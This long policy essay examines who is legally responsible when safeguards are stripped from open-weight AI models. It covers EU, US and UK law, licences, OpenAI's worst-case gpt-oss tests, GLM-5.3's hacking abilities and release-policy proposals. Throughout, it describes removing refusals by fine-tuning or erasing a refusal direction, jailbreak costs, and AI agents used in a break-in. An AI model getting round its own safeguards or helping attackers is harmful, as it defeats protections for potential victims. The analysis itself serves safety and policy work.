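The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission treats them as the provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

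The threshold is high because many European businesses adapt models rather than train their own. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that those making a small modification shouldn't be "unduly burdened" with all the duties of a provider. The threshold still appears to apply. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

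Removing refusals doesn't come close, even when someone does it by fine-tuning. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so it is enough to compare the tokens:

share of original computing ≈ tokens used in fine-tuning ÷ tokens used in original training

The longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered training data used about 300 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion. That is about 0.05% of the original training compute, or about 1/600 of the threshold. This attack was meant to teach a model biology, whereas getting a model to comply again can take only a few examples.

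Erasing the refusal direction takes even less compute because it involves no training. According to Akerman, removing Llama 3.3's refusals in the *Financial Times* test took less than ten minutes on a standard laptop. At 100 trillion operations per second, a generous estimate for a laptop, it could do 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in ten minutes.

If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines let them use a fallback threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which would take the laptop more than ten years. For a model with systemic risk, it is a hundred times higher.

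The programmer may still be legally responsible. The European Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals without a significant loss of ability. An edit like that has little effect on generality or capabilities, but it could plausibly have a significant effect on systemic risk.

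The principle and the one-third figure therefore lead to different conclusions. The amount of computing is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but a poor one for whether it will refuse to help with a cyberattack. A regulator could rely on the principle, since the guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment and leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The programmer's lawyer would cite the FAQ, which treats the one-third figure as the test. The lawyer probably has the better argument until the Commission changes its guidance.

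A hobbyist may also fall outside the rules because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Free models can count, but a company that gives away a stripped model to attract customers would fit that description more easily than someone who uploads one for fun.

Even if the programmer became a provider, the basic duties would cover only the modification. The programmer would have to document the edit and summarise any training data, though a direct edit to the weights might not use any. If the original model posed systemic risk, the stripped copy would also count as a systemic-risk model. The programmer would then also have to notify the Commission, evaluate the copy and mitigate its risks, which seems very hard to do for a model meant to refuse nothing.

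### The repository and the host

Under the guidelines, a party that develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else is the model's provider. The repository's operator therefore has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The operator may have duties under other EU laws on illegal content, but a file that makes a text model comply with more requests isn't obviously illegal. Whether a copy with its safeguards removed stays online depends mostly on the operator's own policy.

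The Irish host may not be the model's provider either. Offering a model through an API is one way of placing it on the market, but the Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available there for the first time. If the programmer's small edit didn't create a new model, the model was already on the market when the host began selling access to it.

If the developer clearly excluded the EU when it released the weights, however, the European Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the provider. The developer's duties can therefore pass to a European firm that ignored the exclusion.

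A host that turns the model into a chatbot may also become the provider of an AI system, the Act's term for a finished product as opposed to the model inside it. Providers of AI systems must follow separate rules, such as marking AI-generated output in a machine-readable way. Marking helps people recognise a fake photograph but does not stop the chatbot from writing malware.

The rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, go further and move responsibility to another company if it substantially modifies such a system or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, with no one-third test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider to help the new one with documentation, known failures and technical access. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system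 must not be turned into a high-risk one. These rules would apply if the Irish firm sold its stripped model to screen job applicants, but not if it sold a general coding assistant.

When a customer removes refusals by fine-tuning a model through an API, the API provider could be responsible for the change, because the Commission's guidelines say that who controls the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. This makes sense, since the provider can test the modified model and refuse to serve it.

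### Europe's new ban on sexual abuse imagery

Suppose the American company's model makes pictures instead of text. EU law has prohibited AI-generated intimate content made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

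Under the ban, supplying a system is illegal if its purpose is to make the banned material. It is also illegal if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system "without requiring significant technical modification" and the supplier hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Using a system, even one without safeguards, is illegal only if the user is trying to make the banned material.

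The European Union lists refusal training, cleaning the training data and filtering outputs as possible safeguards. This law directly addresses whether safeguards work and whether people can get around them, unlike the rules on general-purpose models.

The legal responsibility of open-weight developers depends largely on whether removing refusals counts as a "significant technical modification". Removal seems significant because it permanently changes the weights and can undo most of the model's safety training. But it may be too easy to qualify, since someone with no special skill can do it in minutes with a free tool.

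If removing a safeguard counts as a significant edit, a developer with good refusal training has probably done enough, and the person who removed the safeguard is responsible for what follows. If it doesn't, the developer may need safeguards that survive the edit. Hardly any published defence can keep a language model refusing after a determined attack, so this second reading could make some open-weight image models very hard to release legally in Europe. The developer might then do best to clean the training data so that the model never learns to make explicit images well.

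The first reading seems more likely. The law requires measures that match the state of the art, not perfect ones. Corrections after misuse should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and the law lists "open-source releases" as an example. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, had similarly argued for protecting open-source providers from liability for other people's misuse if they had taken appropriate measures and their systems weren't designed to make sexual deepfakes.

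The Commission could soon settle the point in its guidelines for the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The French programmer faces more legal risk under the ban than under the rules on general-purpose models, because the ban has no computing threshold. An image model stripped of its safeguards might produce the banned material without further modification. The programmer could argue that the ban covers only "systems" and that a bare weights file is a model, not yet a system. The Irish host couldn't argue this, because it runs a complete service.

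None of this applies to the clinic's attacker, because the ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, not a text model whose safeguards were removed to write malware.

### The United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which encourages developers to give the federal government and "trusted partners" early access to their most advanced models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. The government would have up to 30 days to review a model before its release, which PBS reports is shorter than some in the industry expected.

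The review is limited for open-weight models because it takes place before release, and the French programmer acts afterwards. Reviewers who tested only the intact model would learn how often it refuses, but not what it could do once someone removed the refusals. They could ask for a version without refusals, as evaluators of closed models sometimes do, but the developer could decline because the arrangement is voluntary.

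Another part of the order has more legal force. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law, including against people who use AI agents to get data illegally for a criminal purpose. American prosecutors could use that law against the hosting firm's customer if they had jurisdiction. This part of the order creates no new offence of removing a model's safeguards or selling access to a model without them. To convict the programmer or the host of helping with the attack, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the defendant knew about it and intended to help. Somebody who uploads a file for anyone to download usually knows nothing about any particular crime.

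State laws go further than the order because they bind companies, but they too focus on developers. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, New York and California have passed a series of laws regulating frontier models, the most advanced ones. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Someone who removes a safeguard from such a model on a laptop uses far less computing than that, and a host that only runs the model hasn't trained it. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at large developers.

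These laws could still indirectly affect models whose safeguards have been removed. A developer that publishes its weights and must also publish how it manages catastrophic risks will find it awkward not to mention the removal of safeguards. But this pressure falls on the developer before release. Congress may also override some state rules, and a bipartisan draft bill would do so temporarily.

In August 2026, a Palo Alto startup began selling a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The startup both modified the model and hosts it, and it operates in California, but neither the federal order nor SB 53 seems to require it to restore the refusals. Critics complained that it was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and they appear to be mostly right about AI-specific law.

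### The United Kingdom's approach

British law addresses the tool itself in *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The section makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The official copy of the section for England and Wales marks it as prospective, which means it may not yet be in force.

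A related section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers people who make, adapt or supply a tool for producing fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) is non-statutory guidance that helps police apply the new offences but does not add to the law.

Because the offence covers anyone who "adapts" a model, a programmer who alters an image model for this purpose commits it however little time or computing power the work takes. "Supply" could cover a repository or a host, and the child abuse offence can apply to someone who only keeps the file. The Act also makes companies criminally liable when a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, as Clyde & Co explains.

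But for both offences, prosecutors would need to show that someone made or adapted the tool for use in creating the illegal images. That should be easy if the uploader advertises the model for undressing people, and harder if someone removed all of a model's refusals to get franker answers about medicine. Neither offence would cover the French programmer's model, because it generates text rather than images.

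This approach is narrower than the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but it is probably more effective for altered models, because a law that depends on what somebody adapted a tool to do doesn't require anyone to measure the edit. It would be difficult to extend to hacking, though, because a security firm and a criminal may want the same model for the same technical task.

### What a licence can forbid

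A licence is the developer's permission to use and copy the model, and it can include conditions that no law imposes. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 include very few conditions, and neither of these two forbids removing safeguards. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and adds some conditions, such as marking changed files.

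OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, so removing the model's safeguards doesn't in itself breach the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity needed no further permission to remove the model's political censorship and publish the result. The licence would also have allowed Perplexity to remove R1's other refusals.

Some developers write their own licences. Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 include a use policy that bans intentionally removing safety measures, as well as purposes such as making weapons or malware. If the American company in the example had used terms like these, the programmer would have broken them by making the edit, before anyone was harmed, and the customer by writing malware.

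Some of these licence terms might disqualify a model from the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts licences with proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use where there is a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but it says that anyone must be free to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". A ban on using the model to build weapons should therefore be compatible with the exemption, while a ban on editing out its refusals might not be, because it restricts modification.

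Losing the exemption would have limited consequences, since it mostly spares a developer some paperwork, and developers of systemic-risk models don't get it anyway. But it is odd that a company could face extra duties in Europe for telling people to leave its safeguards in place. Llama's terms raise the problem in another way, because they require very large companies to get a separate licence, and the Commission lists limits based on user numbers among the terms that disqualify a licence.

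Licences are hard to enforce. Normally only the developer or another rights holder can sue, and it must first identify the uploader, who may be using a pseudonym. A contract claim may fail against a host that downloaded the stripped copy from the repository without agreeing to any terms. A copyright claim is also uncertain, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are learned numbers that no person wrote.

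The companies' public responses in May 2026 didn't suggest that they were about to take legal action. According to Akerman, Google described the removal of refusals as a familiar technical problem for every open model. Meta only cited its policy of not releasing models with catastrophic risks unless it has mitigated them. GitHub, which hosted the removal tool, said it allows code that could be misused if the code has educational value and benefits the security community. The tool's creator reported more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads, so there were many possible defendants.

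A licence also doesn't determine who pays for the damage to the clinic. Permissive licences usually disclaim all liability, but the clinic never accepted the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't bind it. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability law either. The clinic would have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence, and persuade a court that the developer, the programmer or the host should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it. Its easiest case would be against the customer, but the customer may be the hardest to find and the least able to pay.

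## What should developers, hosts and governments do if safeguards can be undone?

If someone can easily switch off a model's refusals, those refusals are little evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The developer would do better to assess what the model can do when it refuses nothing. An API provider can count refusals, probes and account bans as protection because it controls all three. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals and run the model without probes or account bans.

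Even some open-weight developers accept this. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose judging open weights by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of them. Under this framework, a developer should release weights without restrictions only if the risk would stay acceptable even when copies without safeguards were circulating.

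People disagree about how to judge the risk of a model stripped of its safeguards. It may add very little to the tools attackers already have, but someone who considers the total damage it could do may still find its release unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the added risk, but they also warn that small increases can build up over many releases that each looked fine.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

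Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers further trained a copy of the model, which then refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

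A test on the stages of creating a biological threat shows why it matters to remove refusals before testing a model. Human experts score about 20%. The ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the experts. Anyone who tested only the ordinary version could have concluded that the model had no useful knowledge.

OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped, and no model completed any of the five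 simulated network attacks without hints. The ordinary gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so the attacker had no refusals to remove.

OpenAI says an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High. The company then released the weights.

That decision was reasonable on the evidence, but OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold and made the final judgement. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The team didn't modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to them. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach the High threshold, and thought that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

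In July 2026, Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of removing its own safeguards. The gpt-oss study had published such a test, but Wallace and colleagues set out to measure what the modified model could do, not how well its refusals resisted removal, which Hadley also wants developers to report. The model was also far less capable than the open-weight models of 2026.

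### GLM-5.3 as a test case

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence. A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

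Z.ai listed three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of training are stored in the weights, and the company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used them.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Simple tricks that usually got past those safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

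*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's measurements. The comparison is with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program, in 100 tasks on open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

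GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, scored zero on the second test. Vonk also reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain if governments restricted open-weight models. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest because it sells the chips that run open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). But there is also evidence of GLM-5.3's abilities from sources other than Anthropic. CAISI rated them highly, and Z.ai advertised them. The research group Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. It is much less clear how much harm will follow from these abilities.

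### Have serious attacks followed?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in early October that the people warning about open weights had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail. In a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible change. He thought that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Incidents would have risen, but more like an acceleration of the existing trend than a jump to a new level of risk.

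A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which people in the security industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repairs he now expected.

Lambert is right that building an attack is only one step towards doing harm. Somebody who copied Epoch AI's web page would still have to get victims to visit it. But a month is a short time for anyone to discover a serious intrusion. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 also leaves no records with Z.ai, so investigators might never learn which model the attacker used.

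The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender found before an attacker did. The evidence so far counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it can't rule out a gradual rise in attacks that nobody traces to a particular model.

### The case for open weights

Vonk likes running models on his own machine because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. As he points out, the GLM-5.3 story is about the same thing, since Z.ai can't take that model away from anybody either.

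The most practical benefit of open-weight models is privacy, since a hospital or law firm can use one without sending its records to another company. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that these models give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw.

Independent research also depends on open weights. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models they could download, and other researchers broke the published defences on such models. AISI's Model Transparency team needs weights for some of its work. If every capable model were closed, outsiders could do this research only at a company's invitation and on its terms.

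Open models also push prices down. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small companies test their own networks, but they also help attackers.

The argument for national autonomy became more concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after a US export-control directive. Foreign businesses that had built products on the model learned that a US government decision could end their access to it. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, suspects that Z.ai was taking advantage of anger at Anthropic, including over "silent safeguards" that affected AI researchers.

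That anger points to a broader worry about who decides which safeguards exist. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies had capable models, they would decide what everyone else could ask, and most users couldn't check how those decisions were made. Hugging Face's investigators ran into a mild version of this problem when commercial models refused to read their attack logs.

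These are good reasons for capable open-weight models to exist, but weaker reasons to release a particular model in the same month that it gains a dangerous new ability. A hospital that wants private transcription doesn't need the best hacking model available, and a few months' delay would preserve most of the benefits. The exception is security work, where defenders may want those dangerous abilities.

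### Closed models are misused too

Some supporters of open weights object that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out and an open-weight Chinese model helped to investigate. Criminals also use closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports on people who used its models for hacking, one about an espionage campaign.

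But Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers' requests went through its machines. It can also close an account or adjust a probe once it notices an attack, which nobody can do with a private copy of an open-weight model. This is why Saxe, who knows that people misuse closed models too, worries more about GLM-5.2 than about Mythos.

The provider can respond only after it notices an attack, and by then the model may already have helped. In the Hugging Face case, the provider was running the agents itself with its usual safeguards off, so its power to ban customers was no use.

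Closed models also differ in how well their safeguards work. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security group FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These costs can be roughly compared with the $1,200 for GLM-5.3. A closed model that costs less than that to jailbreak has little advantage until its provider fixes the weakness. After the fix it has a large advantage, because the jailbreak no longer works, while the stripped file can still be used.

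### What each proposal relies on

Every proposal for dealing with removable safeguards depends on someone having power over the model, the hardware or the money. The table shows the limits of each kind of power.

| Proposal | Power it relies on | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or withholding weights | The developer's control before release | Rival developers who publish a similar model |
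| Removal tests before release | The developer's honesty, or a regulator that can demand results | Developers who test weakly or work outside the regulator's reach |
| Customer checks by hosts | The host's control of accounts and machines | People with their own hardware or a less careful host |
| Repository moderation | The site's control of its own downloads | People who share the files elsewhere |
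| Limits on government purchasing | The government's budget | Anyone who doesn't sell to the government |
| Preparing defenders | Organisations' control of their own systems | Attackers who reach unprepared targets first |

### Delaying or withholding weights

A developer has complete control over its weights until it publishes them. Delaying publication is useful if people use the time, for example to find security flaws in software. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview for longer, and its partners found over 10,000 flaws in critical software.

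Finding a flaw is quicker than getting everyone to install the fix, so two weeks was probably too short for most organisations. A developer could instead wait until the makers of the affected software had fixed the worst flaws its model found. Outsiders could then check whether the delay had achieved its purpose.

Permanently withholding a model's weights has limited effect, because another company can publish a similar model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to CAISI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed it that summer, and GLM-5.3 then took the lead. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers could still have used Kimi K3, and a better model might soon have followed.

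Developers can choose options between a closed model and a public download. Tse and colleagues suggest giving access to vetted researchers, or letting approved users download the weights. This keeps some of the benefits for research, but the restrictions stop working if one approved user leaks the file.

A government could require delays, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. But an American law would mainly bind American developers, and the three models that were best at hacking that summer were all Chinese. Wei argues that governments need to cooperate. That would be slow, but it addresses the right problem. Without China's cooperation, a strict American rule might remove only the American models and leave the most capable open weights in circulation.

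### Testing before release

Tse and colleagues say that worst-case testing, using harmful fine-tuning, is necessary before an open-weight release. Z.ai helped write that recommendation. The framework's account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions safety evaluations but gives no result from such a test.

Cost is a poor reason for developers to skip the basic test of trying to remove their own model's safeguards. If an outside team can do this to GLM-5.3 for about $1,200, the company that trained it can afford to do the same. Finding out what the model can do without safeguards costs more, because it takes difficult tests and people who understand the results. Pushing a model's abilities as far as OpenAI did costs even more.

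A developer could still cheat by choosing a weak attack, which can make almost any defence look strong. But anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the test, so a false result wouldn't last long. Closed models have no equivalent check. With open weights, however, outsiders would discover the problem after release, when nobody can recall the file. Developers could avoid this by giving independent testers the weights beforehand, and they already share unreleased models with selected partners.

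The test affects a release only if the developer has decided what result would change its plans. Hadley suggests a controlled release, or none, when a model has dangerous abilities and its safeguards can be removed. Safeguards could be removed from most current models, so in practice the decision depends on how dangerous a model's abilities must be to justify restricting its release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, but they argue that the threshold should be lower than for a closed model because an open release reaches every kind of user at once.

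### Customer checks and repository moderation

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so hosts have some power over who uses them. Hadley wants hosts to investigate customers who run models at scale with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues likewise see the main controls left after release as identity checks and usage monitoring by repositories, hosts and companies that build on the model.

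But a host can choose to check very little, as the Palo Alto startup that sells a stripped GLM-5.3 shows. A law could require every host in a country to run checks, but some customers would move to hosts abroad. Others would rent machines and load the weights themselves, and the cloud company would know about the rental but wouldn't see the prompts.

The cloud company could still check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model. This seems worth doing, because it would affect few ordinary users. But it will only help until a laptop can run a model as capable as GLM-5.3 is now, because attackers then won't need to rent chips.

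Repositories have less power and struggle to track copies. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A repository could use existing methods for inferring which original a modified model came from to find the descendants of a high-risk model, then test whether they still refuse harmful requests before listing them. A determined uploader could still get around this, but casual users would be less likely to end up with a model without safeguards.

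### Limits on government purchasing

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to the news site The Record. They also wanted the United States to develop its own open models.

The government can enforce a rule like this on its suppliers because it pays them. But the rule would do almost nothing about stripped models, since attackers can use them without a federal contract. It makes more sense as a way to avoid depending on software from a rival country. Some suppliers might also break the rule unknowingly by buying a product whose maker doesn't disclose which model it contains.

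A ban by country of origin would also restrict defenders. A federal contractor in Hugging Face's position during the break-in would have one fewer option. American open models could fill the gap, but people could strip the safeguards from those too. To improve safeguards, a government could instead require its suppliers to show which safeguards run on the models they use, wherever the models come from.

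### Preparing defenders

The remaining proposal is to make attacks fail even when the attacker has a capable model with no safeguards. A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should put more effort into securing computer systems and less into mandatory safeguards and export bans, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Defenders can fix their own systems without anyone else's cooperation, which is a big advantage over the other proposals.

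How much time developers, hosts and governments have to act depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models against a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks, and none has active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly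 smaller.

AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on Anthropic's two tests, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That delay fits AISI's range, though this is only one model and a narrow set of skills.

A large software company with early access to the best closed models can find and repair many flaws in four to seven months. A town council or a small clinic may not have that access, and may take months to install a fix that already exists. Closed developers could therefore help most by giving early access to the people who maintain widely used software, since each repair protects many users. Governments could pay for the installation work that small organisations put off.

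This strategy works better against hacking than against biological weapons. AISI measured the lag only for cyber abilities and warns against applying it to others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but there is no such fix for a new pathogen. Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that make DNA to check the sequences customers order, a defence that doesn't depend on any model's safeguards. Until such checks are in place, developers have a stronger reason to withhold the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon than those of a model that is good at finding bugs.
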